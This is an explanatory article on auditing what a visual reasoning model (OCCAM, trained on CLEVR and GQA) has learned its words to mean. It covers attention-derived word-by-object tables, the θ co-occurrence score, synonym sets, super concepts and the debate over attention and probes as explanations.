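# Grouping a visual reasoning model's words into synonym sets and super concepts to check what it has learned

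## Visual reasoning models and the words they learn

A visual reasoning model is a neural network that answers questions about an image when the answer depends on several facts about the objects in it. To give the colour of the cube to the left of the big sphere, for example, it has to find the sphere, find the cube to its left and return the cube's colour. Some of these models are trained only on images, questions and correct answers. The training data includes no labels marking the cube in the picture, and no information that "block" is another word for "cube", that "shiny" is used for metal objects, or that a red object cannot also be green. The trained model can still answer questions that use these words, and anyone who wants to rely on it has reason to ask what it has learned each word to mean.

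Test accuracy only partly shows what a model has learned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Visual Reasoning via Induced Symbolic Space*, trained a model in this way on CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes with questions about them. It got 99.4% of new questions right, against 92.6% for people. But a right answer does not always depend on every word in the question. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, discuss the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with two cubes, both brown. A model that ignored "behind the cylinder" would still answer brown.

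Johnson and colleagues also trained several models on scenes in which cubes were only gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were only red, green, purple or cyan. They then tested the models on scenes with the two palettes swapped. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the best model's accuracy fell from 85% to 51%. The model had most likely learned a concept of "red" that mixed colour with shape, which could not be seen from its score on the original scenes.

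### From image and question to answer

The model takes an image and a question in ordinary English and returns one answer from a fixed list. On CLEVR the list has 28 entries: yes, no, the whole numbers from zero to ten, and fifteen attribute values such as "red" and "cube". CLEVR's answers use one standard name per value, so "block", a synonym for "cube", appears only in questions. The model's answers therefore never show directly which objects it would count as blocks.

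Features are the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image. Many earlier models kept one list for each patch of the image, and a patch might hold half a cube and some floor. Object-level features are one list per object. In the model of Wang and colleagues, a detector network first draws a box around every object, and a second network turns the whole image into a grid of features. The model mixes in a summary of the entire image, then averages the part of the grid inside each box to get that object's list. The summary gives each list some information about the other objects, and Wang and colleagues describe it as crucial. It raised accuracy on CLEVR from 99.0% to 99.4%, which removed about 40% of the remaining errors.

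The model converts the question in a similar way. Each word becomes a list of numbers, called its embedding, and another network condenses the whole question into a further list. The model then works through a fixed number of steps. At each step it forms a weighted mix of the question's words, which determines what to look for, and compares that mix with every object to give each one a score. A standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model uses these weights to average the objects' features and stores the result in a working memory for the next step.

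These weights are the model's attention over objects. A model that has learned the word "red" should give red objects high weights and the rest low ones when it processes that word, so the weights can be used to see which words the model applies to which objects. The number of steps matters for long questions. The model of Wang and colleagues reached 94.3% on CLEVR with four steps, 98.6% with eight and 99.4% with twelve, while sixteen brought no further gain. They suspect that a model with few steps cannot follow a question through all its hops from object to object.

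### CLEVR and GQA

Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR as a diagnostic test, with images simple enough that a model's failures would come mostly from its reasoning. Each image shows three to ten objects. Every object has one of three shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), two sizes, two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colours. Four spatial relations hold between objects (left, right, in front and behind). The dataset has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions.

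A program chooses each object's attributes at random, so in the standard scenes an object's colour doesn't help predict its shape. Another program writes the questions from templates and computes the right answers from the description of the scene. It also rejects some questions so that the possible answers come up about equally often within a family of similar questions. A model that is not given the image therefore gains little by guessing, and answers about 12.5% of colour questions correctly.

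Johnson and colleagues gave the question program synonyms so that its wording would vary. In *Visual Concept-Metaconcept Learning*, Han, Mao and colleagues (2020) count 22 words for CLEVR's attributes, seven more than its fifteen attribute values. The extra words include "block" for a cube and "ball" for a sphere. CLEVR is convenient for studying learned vocabularies because its creators decided which words mean the same and which values are mutually exclusive, so the correct grouping is known.

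*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) has no such clean record. It contains 22,669,678 generated questions about 113,018 real photographs, with a vocabulary of 3,097 words and 1,878 possible answers. Hudson and Manning started from Visual Genome, in which human annotators had described photographs in free text, naming the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. They corrected typos, merged synonyms, dropped rare or vague terms and sorted the rest into categories such as animals, fruits, colours and materials. They drafted the categories using similarity between word embeddings, then corrected them by hand. The resulting ontology, a structured list of what the dataset covers, has 1,740 objects, 620 attributes and 330 relations in 60 categories and subcategories.

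This ontology is a much weaker standard than CLEVR's for checking a model's word groups. Its makers relied on their own judgement, with some help from patterns in text, to group words whose boundaries are often unclear. For instance, Hudson and Manning used a manual list to stop the question program from choosing a false alternative too close to the true attribute, such as pink for orange. The annotations are also sparse. Every CLEVR object has all four of its attributes recorded, but a GQA object has only about one to three, so a missing "wooden" label is poor evidence that a table is made of something else.

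The models also do worse than people on GQA. People answer 89.3% of its questions correctly, while the model of Wang and colleagues answers 56.2%, so any grouping based on that model's outputs will reproduce some of its mistakes. Object-level features seem to help. Hudson and Manning measured how much of a model's attention fell on the part of the photograph that the question was about, and found around 80% with object features and 43% with patch features.

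### Words, concepts and two kinds of group

A question about a small red metal cube in CLEVR might refer to it with any of the words "small", "tiny", "red", "metal", "shiny", "cube" and "block". A concept is a property or relation that the model can ascribe to objects, and one or more words may express it. These seven words express four concepts.

A synonym set consists of the words that a model applies to the same objects, treated as names of one concept. If the model has learned CLEVR's vocabulary as its makers intended, the seven words fall into four sets: "small" with "tiny", "metal" with "shiny", "cube" with "block", and "red" alone. A super concept is a group of concepts of which an object can have only one. The cube is red and so cannot be blue, and being a cube it cannot be a sphere. CLEVR has four super concepts for the properties of single objects, listed here with some of the words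 for each concept (semicolons separate the concepts):

| Super concept | Concepts and words |
|---|---|
| Colour | gray; red; blue; green; brown; purple; cyan; yellow |
| Shape | cube, block; sphere, ball; cylinder |
| Size | large, big; small, tiny |
| Material | metal, shiny; rubber, matte |

Relations work the same way, except that they hold of pairs of objects. "Left" and "right" form one super concept, "front" and "behind" another.

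A synonym set is defined by how a model uses words, so it can include words that are not synonyms in ordinary English. Han and colleagues point out that if a learner sees the word "red" only with red cubes, the word could refer to the color or to the shape. If every cube in the images were red and every red object were a cube, a model could apply "red" and "cube" to exactly the same objects, and the two words would form one synonym set.

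Super concepts can be confusing in a different way, because Wang and colleagues call them "hypernyms". A hypernym is ordinarily a word for a wider class, as "animal" is to "dog". Han and colleagues use the example of *Sterna*, a genus of seabirds that includes the Arctic tern. Every dog is an animal, so both words describe the same object, and "pet" may describe it as well. The members of a super concept are mutually exclusive, and its name doesn't describe any object. A cube can be red, for example, but it can't be "colour". In a record of which words apply to which objects, a hypernym appears as a word whose objects include all those of some narrower word, whereas a super concept appears as several words with no objects in common. Wang and colleagues mean the exclusive kind, since they add the condition that an object can have only one concept from each group. Han and colleagues distinguish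 the two relations from the start, describing "red" and "green" as being of the same kind and *Sterna* as a hypernym.

### What an audit of the vocabulary asks

An audit of a model's vocabulary checks which words the model treats as synonyms, which distinctions it misses, and which categories it has learned. On CLEVR, for example, if "cube" and "block" end up in separate synonym sets, the model applies them to different objects and may answer a question differently when only the wording changes. If "blue" and "cyan" end up in the same set, the model does not tell the two colours apart. If it applies both "red" and "green" to many of the same objects, it has not learned that an object has only one colour, even if it does well on the usual questions.

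When a model applies two words to the same objects, the auditor can't tell from its verdicts alone whether it has correctly merged synonyms, such as "small" and "tiny", or wrongly merged distinct concepts, such as "blue" and "cyan". That requires knowledge from outside the model, which CLEVR's question program supplies in full. For photographs, the auditor has to rely on human judgement, and people may disagree over whether "stone" and "concrete" should be one concept.

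### Where the idea came from

Researchers developed the idea between 2019 and 2022. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, by Mao, Gan, Kohli and colleagues (2019), presented a model that learned visual concepts and words from images paired with questions and answers. According to *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), it started with small scenes and simple questions and moved on to harder ones. Han and colleagues also had a model learn relations between concepts, using extra questions such as whether red and green describe the same property of objects. Wang and colleagues recovered synonym sets and super concepts without extra questions, from the judgments of a model that was already trained. *Visual Superordinate Abstraction for Robust Concept Learning*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), made the exclusive categories part of training. They did this because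 they had found that when they changed red objects to a lighter red, the model by Mao and colleagues became much worse at judging whether the objects were metal or spheres. Zheng and colleagues present their work as the first to learn such a hierarchy from ordinary question-answer data, which seems to conflict with what Wang and colleagues had done two years earlier, unless the claim covers only learning during training. All of these were small models built for the purpose. The one by Wang and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers and, on CLEVR, could represent up to twelve objects per image. Present vision-language models are general systems that reason in running text. In a transcript in *ReGround* (2026), one of them writes while counting similar objects that "rubber" typically implies matte, but this does not establish that it applies the two words to the same things.

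## Recording which words the model applies to which objects

Before grouping a model's words, an auditor needs to know which objects the model applies each word to. Wang and colleagues record this in a word-by-object table, with a one if the model applies the word to the object and a zero otherwise. They fill the table from the attention scores of their own model, OCCAM (object-centric compositional attention model), after training it to answer questions.

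### How OCCAM scores an object for a word

OCCAM's reasoning part is a chain of MAC (memory, attention and composition) cells, one for each reasoning step. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, designed the cell for a network that processed patches of an image. Wang and colleagues kept the cell but gave it one list of features per detected object, so each attention weight corresponds to one object.

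Each cell has three units. The control unit forms a weighted mix of the question's words, called the control signal. The read unit scores the objects and averages their features, and the write unit merges that average into the memory. In one of Hudson and Manning's examples, the network attends to a tiny blue block in its first step, the cyan sphere in front of the block in its second, and the purple cylinder that the question is about in its third.

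For each object in the image, the read unit first multiplies the object's features by the memory, number by number, to measure how the object relates to earlier results. It then adds the object's own features back in, because an object can matter to the question without any link to those results. Finally, it multiplies the combined features by the control signal and reduces the product to a single raw score. A softmax turns the raw scores of all the objects into attention weights.

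The network matches words to objects in the raw scores, because Hudson and Manning deliberately kept the question and the image apart everywhere else in the cell. The control signal affects what enters the memory only through attention weights and gates. Wang and colleagues use the raw scores to identify which words the model applies to which objects.

To score objects for "red", the researchers replace the control signal with the embedding of "red" and set the memory to its starting value, a fixed list of numbers that contains no information about the image. A control signal is a weighted average of word embeddings, so using the embedding of "red" is equivalent to OCCAM putting all the weight on that word.

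The method uses raw scores because softmax weights depend on the rest of the image. If a scene has four equally red objects, each gets at most a quarter of the attention for "red", while a single red object can get nearly all of it. In a scene with no red objects, the weights still add up to one. Raw scores don't have this problem, but training doesn't force them to be comparable between images. Adding the same amount to every score in an image leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the scores in one image could all be higher than those in another without affecting any answer. To find out whether a single cut-off works for a word across the whole dataset, one has to look at the scores.

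### From scores to ones and zeros

Wang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 goes through the training questions twice. It starts with a list of property words, such as "red" and "cube", and a list of relation words, such as "left". On the first pass, whenever a question contains a property word, the algorithm scores every object in the image for that word and adds the scores to that word's collection, so the collection for "red" ends up with scores from every image that has a question containing "red".

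Wang and colleagues plotted these collections and found two peaks for each word. For "red", the low peak comes from objects the model doesn't treat as red and the high peak from objects it does. They fit a mixture model with two bell curves to each collection and use the boundary between the curves as the cutoff between "applies" and "does not apply". Each word gets its own cutoff, and no human has to label any objects.

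On the second pass, the algorithm labels every object for each property word in the question. The label is one if the object's score for that word is above the word's cut, and zero otherwise. This produces a large set of examples, each made up of an object's features, a word's embedding and a label.

These labels leave many gaps. CLEVR has about ten training questions per image, and if none of them contains "cyan", no object in that image gets a label for "cyan". Wang and colleagues fill the gaps with a classifier trained on the labels. It takes an object's features and a word's embedding, combines them in much the same way as the read unit does, and returns a number between zero and one. They run the classifier on every pair of object and property word, and enter a one in the table wherever the result is above 0.5.

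Part of the table might look like this (the descriptions of the objects are only there to help the reader):

| Object | small | tiny | big | cube | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (small cube) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B (big cube) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (small sphere) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D (big sphere) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which objects a word describes. "Small" and "tiny" have identical columns, "cube" and "ball" never have a one in the same row, and "small" and "cube" overlap on one object out of four. Wang and colleagues later turn such comparisons into a score for each pair of words.

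The ones and zeros are the classifier's output, so they reflect OCCAM only indirectly. If a cut is in the wrong place, the classifier learns wrong labels. Where there was no label, it predicts one from other objects, and the prediction may differ from the score OCCAM would have given. An auditor can check for this by keeping some labelled examples out of the classifier's training and measuring how often it reproduces their labels for each word.

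### Relations between objects

"Left" describes an object's position relative to another object. The cube may be left of the sphere and right of the cylinder, so the table for relation words has one row for each ordered pair of objects. A scene with six objects has 30 such pairs.

Wang and colleagues score pairs involving the sphere by passing the sphere's features and the starting memory through the write unit. This gives a memory that contains the sphere, as if OCCAM had just found it. The read unit then uses this memory to score the other objects for "left". A high score for the cube means that the model treats the cube as left of the sphere. They repeat the process with the cube in memory to check whether the model treats the sphere as left of the cube. The rest of the procedure is the same as for properties, except that it uses a second classifier that takes the features of two objects.

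The two peaks overlap for relation words. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pairs of objects for which it is hard to say whether the relation holds, such as two objects at the same depth in the scene for the word "front". A CLEVR object's colour is one of eight fixed values, but its position can vary continuously, so there will always be pairs close to the boundary, and their labels are close to arbitrary. The algorithm may add to the overlap because, as printed, its first pass also scores each object relative to itself, and only the second pass leaves out these self-comparisons. In a scene with five objects, they make up a fifth of the scores for a relation word.

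Relations also allow a consistency check, because if one object is in front of a second, the second should be behind the first. Wang and colleagues print the relations for a sample scene with three objects. The entries for "left" and "right" mirror each other, but the entries for "behind" list objects 0 and 2 as behind each other. The model may have misclassified a relation, or the drawing may contain an error. An auditor could count such contradictions over the whole dataset to estimate how many of the model's relation classifications are wrong, without knowing the correct ones.

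### When the scores don't form two peaks

A mixture model with two curves will fit both to any set of numbers, even one with a single peak. The word "thing" in CLEVR's questions applies to every object, so its scores should form a single peak. The model would still split that peak, and the table would then record some objects as things and others as not. Algorithm 1 takes its word lists as input, so someone has to leave such words out beforehand.

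A single peak can also mean that the model never learned the word. The height of the scores doesn't distinguish the two cases, because training doesn't fix their overall level. Asking the model questions that contain the word can help, because a model that has learned "thing" will answer them correctly. In either case, the auditor should look at the histogram before trusting the column, and check whether two curves fit the scores better than one.

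Partly separated peaks cause a less visible problem. Suppose both curves have the same spread σ, and a share p of the scores belongs to the upper one. If the means are a distance d apart, the boundary lies above their midpoint by

(σ² / d) × ln((1 − p) / p).

For a word that describes one object in eight, the logarithm is about 1.95. If the means are 8σ apart, the boundary moves up by only 0.24σ and almost every object lands on the correct side. If they are 2σ apart, it moves up by 0.97σ, almost to the mean of the upper curve, so nearly half of the objects that belong to that curve get a zero. The histogram has only one peak at this distance, which warns the auditor. Without this warning, two synonyms could lose different objects and get different columns, even though the model treats them alike.

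Rare words have too few scores for a reliable fit. If a word occurs in 20 questions about scenes with six objects each and describes one object in eight, its collection has 120 scores, and only about 15 belong to the upper curve. This mostly isn't a problem with CLEVR's small vocabulary, but GQA's is much larger. The auditor can split a word's scores at random into two halves, fit each half and compare the cuts. If the cuts differ a lot, the word's column isn't reliable enough to use. More scores won't necessarily help, because a model that has seen a word only a few times may not have learned it well.

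### Whether attention shows what the model uses

Algorithm 1 assumes that OCCAM's attention scores for a word reflect how the model uses that word to answer questions. Researchers studying text networks have argued over a closely related assumption. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks to classify texts, answer questions about them and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, it should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

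Neither was consistently true. One network rated a film review as negative with much of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that put the attention on "was" and left the prediction essentially unchanged. They also compared attention with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would alter the output. Average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for networks with a recurrent encoder, which passes information along the text from word to word, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

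For networks that encoded each word separately, the averages were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that recurrent encoders do worse because the features at one position can contain information from any other word, so attention to "waste" may really be attention to something else in the sentence. OCCAM is somewhere in between, because an object's features come mainly from inside its box but also include a summary of the whole image. High attention to the cube is therefore fairly good evidence that the model is using the cube, though some of the information there may be about other objects.

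Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time, separately from the part of the network that computes them. Changing them this way doesn't show that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the attention differed less from the original than in Jain and Wallace's examples.

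They then tested whether the altered attention was as informative as the original by giving both sets of weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false positives, was 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the altered attention. The original attention had captured information about which words matter that the altered attention had mostly lost. On one of the four datasets, hospital records of anaemia, the original and altered attention did equally well.

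Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. For sorting news articles by topic, a network with equal weights scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights, so changing the weights in that network can't show much. They still conceded that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction. They didn't test question answering. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to extend their method to that task, but it didn't produce networks with different attention. This is mildly reassuring for OCCAM, although the failure may come from the method.

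For OCCAM, the reply seems stronger than the objection. All information about the image reaches the model's memory through the attention weights, so a version with equal weights would have trouble telling objects apart. Algorithm 1 also relies on a narrower claim than the one in dispute, because it uses attention to sort objects by a word, not to explain an answer. On CLEVR, an auditor can check this sorting against the dataset's record of each object.

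The remaining weakness is that Algorithm 1 tests each property word alone, with the starting memory. In a real question, OCCAM may reach "red" at its fifth step, when its memory holds earlier results and its control signal mixes several words, so its scores could differ from those in the table. An auditor can check this by running real questions with attention blocked to the objects that the table marks as red and seeing whether the answers change.

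### Asking the model directly

The most direct alternative to using attention scores is to ask the model yes/no questions about whether each word applies to each object. This tests the whole path from image to answer, and it works even when developers don't release the model's internals. It takes one question per object-word pair, so 1,000 objects and 22 words require 22,000 questions.

It is hard to ask the model about one particular object. The question "Is there a red thing left of the cylinder?" tests "red" only if the model also applies "left" and "cylinder" correctly and there is just one object to the left of the cylinder. With OCCAM, an auditor could supply the features of a single object and ask whether there is a red thing. However, OCCAM was trained on scenes with at least three objects, so it might behave differently with one.

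A model's answers sometimes don't match its attention. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on 100 failures of LLaVA-1.5, an openly available vision-language model, on questions about whether an object is present. In about 15% of them, the model attended only to the right object but still answered that it was absent, for example by attending to a chair and answering "No" to "Is there a chair?" In about 22% of the cases it answered correctly, its attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

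In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the first pattern in several families of vision-language models. They used photographs in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for the answer. The models' deeper layers gave that region much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting the attended region raised accuracy without further training, which suggests that the models had located information they weren't fully using. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) likewise reports almost no correlation between the spatial pattern of attention and correct answers in three such models, although they needed attention to answer at all.

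A yes/no answer can also come from general knowledge instead of the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes models that fail to count unusual features, such as the legs of a three-legged animal, because they rely on memorised knowledge of such animals. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attended to the right details while making this mistake. Yes/no answers are the better record for auditing a model's outputs. Attention is more useful for finding out whether a wrong answer began with the matching of words to objects or somewhere later. When both are available, it makes sense to fill the table from attention and check a sample of cells with questions.

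### Comparing embeddings

The auditor can also compare a word's embedding with an object's features, for instance by measuring the angle between the two lists of numbers. This takes very little compute and gives a score for every cell of the table, including words that don't occur in any question about the image. The auditor still needs to choose a cutoff score for each word, and the problems with single peaks remain.

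Measuring the angle between a word's embedding and an object's embedding works best for models trained to place words and matching objects close together. OCCAM wasn't trained this way, and its read unit passes the object's features through several learned layers before comparing them with a word, so the angle between the unprocessed embeddings may mean very little. Algorithm 1 can be seen as a comparison of embeddings that includes these layers.

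### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal features. To probe for "red", an auditor trains a classifier on the features of many correctly labeled objects to tell the red ones from the rest. CLEVR includes these labels. Probes work at any layer of almost any model and don't require an attention score for each object. But a successful probe may have learned the distinction itself, or it may have found information that the model never uses.

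*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for the first problem. Its probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence from features computed by the network ELMo. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label in place of its part of speech. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them, so a good probe should do well on the real task and badly on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in performance selectivity, and found that popular probes had low selectivity.

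The choice of layer can depend on whether probes are judged by accuracy or by selectivity, which is the gap between their accuracy on real labels and on random ones. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of speech, but those on its second layer were much more selective. For CLEVR, an auditor could give each of the 96 combinations of shape, size, material and colour a random label. If a probe learns these labels as easily as it learns "red", its success with "red" is weak evidence of how the model represents colour.

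Other researchers have questioned the test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that memorising is part of knowing a language, most obviously when learning words, so a probe shouldn't be penalised for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one, so it depends on the features as well as the probe. These objections make selectivity hard to interpret as an exact number, but a probe that handles random labels just as well as real ones still gives an auditor little evidence of what the model has learned.

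Selectivity doesn't address the second problem, because a model can contain information it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers that had learned to count objects. These networks process an image as a sequence of patches. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but those patches no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches did influence the answer, but a probe could barely read the count from them, so an auditor who relied on probe accuracy would have picked the wrong layer.

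To find out whether a model uses what a probe has found, an auditor has to change the features and watch the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports such a test, in which the features a probe relied on most had little overlap with those that drove the model's behaviour. Removing features that mattered to both changed the output far more often than removing those that mattered only to the probe. The way the probe is trained also matters. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary linear probes on a small transformer predicted their target well but failed when the researchers intervened on the features the probes had found. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly passed, as long as the researchers used interventions to choose the strength of the penalty.

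The classifier in Algorithm 1 is also a probe, but it learns from OCCAM's attention scores instead of correct labels. If OCCAM gives blue and cyan objects similar scores for both words, the classifier will give them similar labels, and the table will show that the model confuses the two colours. A probe trained on CLEVR's records might separate the colours perfectly and hide this confusion.

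## Scoring pairs of words and forming synonym sets

Wang and colleagues compare the columns of the word-by-object table two at a time. For each pair of words they compute a co-occurrence score, θ. It is the share of the second word's objects that the first word also describes, plus the same share the other way round:

θ(a, b) = P(a | b) + P(b | a)

Here P(a | b) is the probability that word a describes an object, given that word b does.

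In the table of four objects in the previous section, "small" and "tiny" score 1 + 1 = 2, "cube" and "ball" score 0, and "small" and "cube" score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Two words score exactly 2 only if their columns are identical, and exactly 0 only if their columns never have a one in the same row.

Scores in between depend on how common the words are. Let p(a) and p(b) be the base rates of the two words, meaning the share of all objects that each describes, and let p(a, b) be the share that both describe. Then P(a | b) is p(a, b) / p(b), and P(b | a) is p(a, b) / p(a). Adding the two fractions gives

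θ(a, b) = [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] × [p(a) + p(b)].

The first bracket is the lift, which is how often the two words describe the same object divided by how often they would if they were independent. So θ is the lift times the sum of the base rates. Exclusive words have a lift of 0 and score 0. Synonyms with base rate p have a lift of 1/p and base rates that sum to 2p, so they score 2. Independent words have a lift of 1, so they score the sum of their base rates.

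Unrelated words have no fixed score. A θ of 0.8 could come from two independent words that each describe 40% of objects. It could also come from two words that each describe 4% of objects and occur together ten times as often as chance predicts, or from two that each describe 60% and occur together less often than chance predicts. The auditor also has to look at the lift to tell these cases apart.

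### Scores for CLEVR's vocabulary

Johnson and colleagues use a program that picks each object's attributes at random. If every value is equally likely, a colour word has a base rate of 1/8, a shape word 1/3, and a size or material word 1/2. From these rates, we can calculate the scores that a model with a perfect vocabulary would produce.

Wang and colleagues list 27 words for the properties of single objects. Five are plurals such as "cubes", which explains why Han and colleagues count only 22. The 27 words form 351 pairs:

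| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | θ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive, such as "red" and "green" | 70 | 0 |
| Colour with shape | 80 | 0.46 |
| Colour with size or material | 72 | 0.63 |
| Shape with size or material | 90 | 0.83 |
| Size with material | 20 | 1.00 |
| Synonyms, such as "cube" and "block" | 19 | 2 |

The 262 pairs that are neither synonymous nor exclusive average about 0.67, well below the middle of the scale. A rule that called every pair below 0.5 exclusive and every pair above 1.5 synonymous would find all 19 synonym pairs, but it would also call all 80 colour–shape pairs exclusive, which is more than the 70 pairs that really are. For example, it would treat "red" and "cube" as exclusive, although the scenes contain many red cubes.

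Wang and colleagues avoid fixed cutoffs by fitting a mixture model with three bell curves to the scores. The curves start with means of 0, 1 and 2. The fitting program divides each score among the curves in proportion to how well each one fits it, recalculates each curve's mean, spread and size from its share of the scores, and repeats. On the ideal scores in the table, the middle curve should end up with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. A colour–shape pair at 0.46 is then an ordinary member of the middle group. If the exclusive pairs scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the boundary between the two groups falls at about 0.15.

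The program should run until the assignments stop changing. A score of 0.46 is slightly nearer to 0 than to 1, so the first round can assign most colour–shape pairs to the exclusive curve, and later rounds move them out only gradually. The program also needs a minimum spread for each curve, because a curve fitted to 70 scores of exactly 0 would otherwise become infinitely narrow.

Like the two-curve model for attention scores, the three-curve model returns all its groups even when the data contain fewer. CLEVR's fifteen standard names, for example, form 105 pairs, none of them synonymous, so no scores lie near 2, where the top curve starts. That curve may shift down to the four size–material pairs at 1.00, which would make "small" and "metal" synonyms. Relation words have the same problem. "Left", "right", "front" and "behind" form six pairs, of which two are exclusive and four should score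 about 1, while three bell curves have eight adjustable numbers. Wang and colleagues fit a separate three-curve model to the relation words and still report the right groups, but with only six scores it is safer to read them directly. For larger vocabularies, the auditor should check that the top curve's mean is close to 2 before accepting its pairs as synonyms.

### A reversal in the published method

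Wang and colleagues reverse the θ scale in their method section, which matters to anyone implementing the method. They write that θ tends to 0 for synonyms and to 2 for exclusive words. They then form concepts from the pairs in the curve that starts at 0, and super concepts from the pairs in the curve that starts at 2. But identical columns score 2 under their formula, and in their results section they report scores close to 2 for synonyms and close to 0 for words within one super concept.

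The two curves have to be swapped, so that synonym sets come from the curve near 2 and super concepts from the curve near 0. Wang and colleagues report correct groups for CLEVR, so the mistake is probably only in the text and not in their code.

Code that followed the text would merge all eight colours into one concept, because all 28 pairs of colours score 0, and it would treat "cube" and "block" as mutually exclusive. The mistake would be obvious on CLEVR but might not be with the hundreds of attributes in GQA. A word and its plural should score close to 2, so they make a useful test of an implementation.

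### From pairs to sets

A synonym set can have more than two words, so the scored pairs have to be combined. Wang and colleagues require every pair of words in a set to qualify. This is easy with ideal CLEVR scores, where "cube", "cubes", "block" and "blocks" have identical columns and all six of their pairs score 2. The 27 words fall into fifteen sets.

With real scores, word a may match b, and b may match c, while a doesn't match c. For example, suppose fourteen objects range from pure yellow to pure orange, and a model applies "yellow" to the first ten, "amber" to the third through the twelfth, and "orange" to the last ten. "Yellow" and "amber" share eight objects and score 1.6, as do "amber" and "orange". "Yellow" and "orange" share six and score 1.2. With a cutoff of 1.5, "yellow" and "orange" both match "amber" but don't match each other.

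How far apart the outer words can be depends on the other two scores. If all three words describe equally many objects, then

θ(a, c) ≥ θ(a, b) + θ(b, c) − 2.

If two of the scores are 1.95, the third must be at least 1.9. If two are 1.6, the third must be at least 1.2. If two are 1, the third has no guaranteed minimum, so a and c could be exclusive. Chains like this are mainly a problem, then, when the cut is low.

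The Stanford NLP Group's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* describes two standard ways to treat a chain. Single-link clustering joins items whenever a path of qualifying pairs connects them, so "yellow", "amber" and "orange" would form one set. Complete-link clustering, the rule Wang and colleagues state, joins items only if every pair qualifies. The Stanford NLP Group warns that single-link clusters can grow into long chains whose ends have little in common. Complete-link clusters are compact but sensitive to outliers. For instance, if OCCAM has learned "blocks" poorly, one low score between "blocks" and "cube" is enough to keep them in separate sets.

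The strict rule is the better default for synonym sets because wrongly including a word does more harm than wrongly leaving one out. Wang and colleagues measure how strongly a concept applies to an object by taking the highest classifier output among the words in its set. If all three colour words were in one set, the concept would cover all fourteen objects, although no single word covers more than ten. A word wrongly left out appears as a separate concept with a high score to its neighbours, so an auditor can see that something needs checking.

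When a chain turns up, the auditor should first check whether the failed pair is noise by recomputing θ on random samples of the images. If "yellow" and "orange" score above the cut in some samples and below it in others, the auditor should report that the data is insufficient to decide whether they belong together. If they score below the cut in every sample, "amber" should go with whichever word it matches better, with a note that it nearly matches the other. In the example the two scores are equal, so the choice would be arbitrary, and leaving "amber" in a set of its own may be more informative.

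### Where to put the cut

A fixed threshold is the simplest method, and for synonyms on CLEVR it works as well as any other. No ideal score falls between 1.00 and 2, so every threshold in that range gives the same sets. Vocabularies for photographs may have no such gap, and the choice of threshold would then partly determine the sets.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matches features from two language models, Mamba and Pythia, by how often they are active at the same time. It uses Jaccard overlap, the share of cases in which both features are active among those in which at least one is. The best matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. The researchers called pairs above 0.35 "aligned" and say they based this cutoff on the observed range, not on theory. Even the best pair overlapped in only about 41% of cases, so "aligned" features here are far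 from having the same meaning.

A mixture model sets the cutoff from the data, which helps separate exclusive words from unrelated ones but is less useful for finding synonyms in a large vocabulary. The 620 attributes in GQA's ontology would form 191,890 pairs. If 100 of those were synonyms, they would make up about 0.05% of the scores, against 5% on CLEVR. The model can then fit the data better by using its third curve for finer detail among the unrelated pairs than by using it for the synonyms. A bell curve is also the wrong shape for synonym scores, because it is symmetric and they cluster just below the maximum of 2.

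Hierarchical clustering starts with each word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. The resulting tree shows the score at which each merge happened. The auditor still has to choose where to cut the tree, but can see what a slightly higher or lower cut would change. Complete-link clustering with a cut at 1.5 also ensures that every pair in a set scores at least 1.5. For a large vocabulary, this seems the safest of the three methods if the auditor reports how the sets change as the cut moves.

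### How θ compares with other measures

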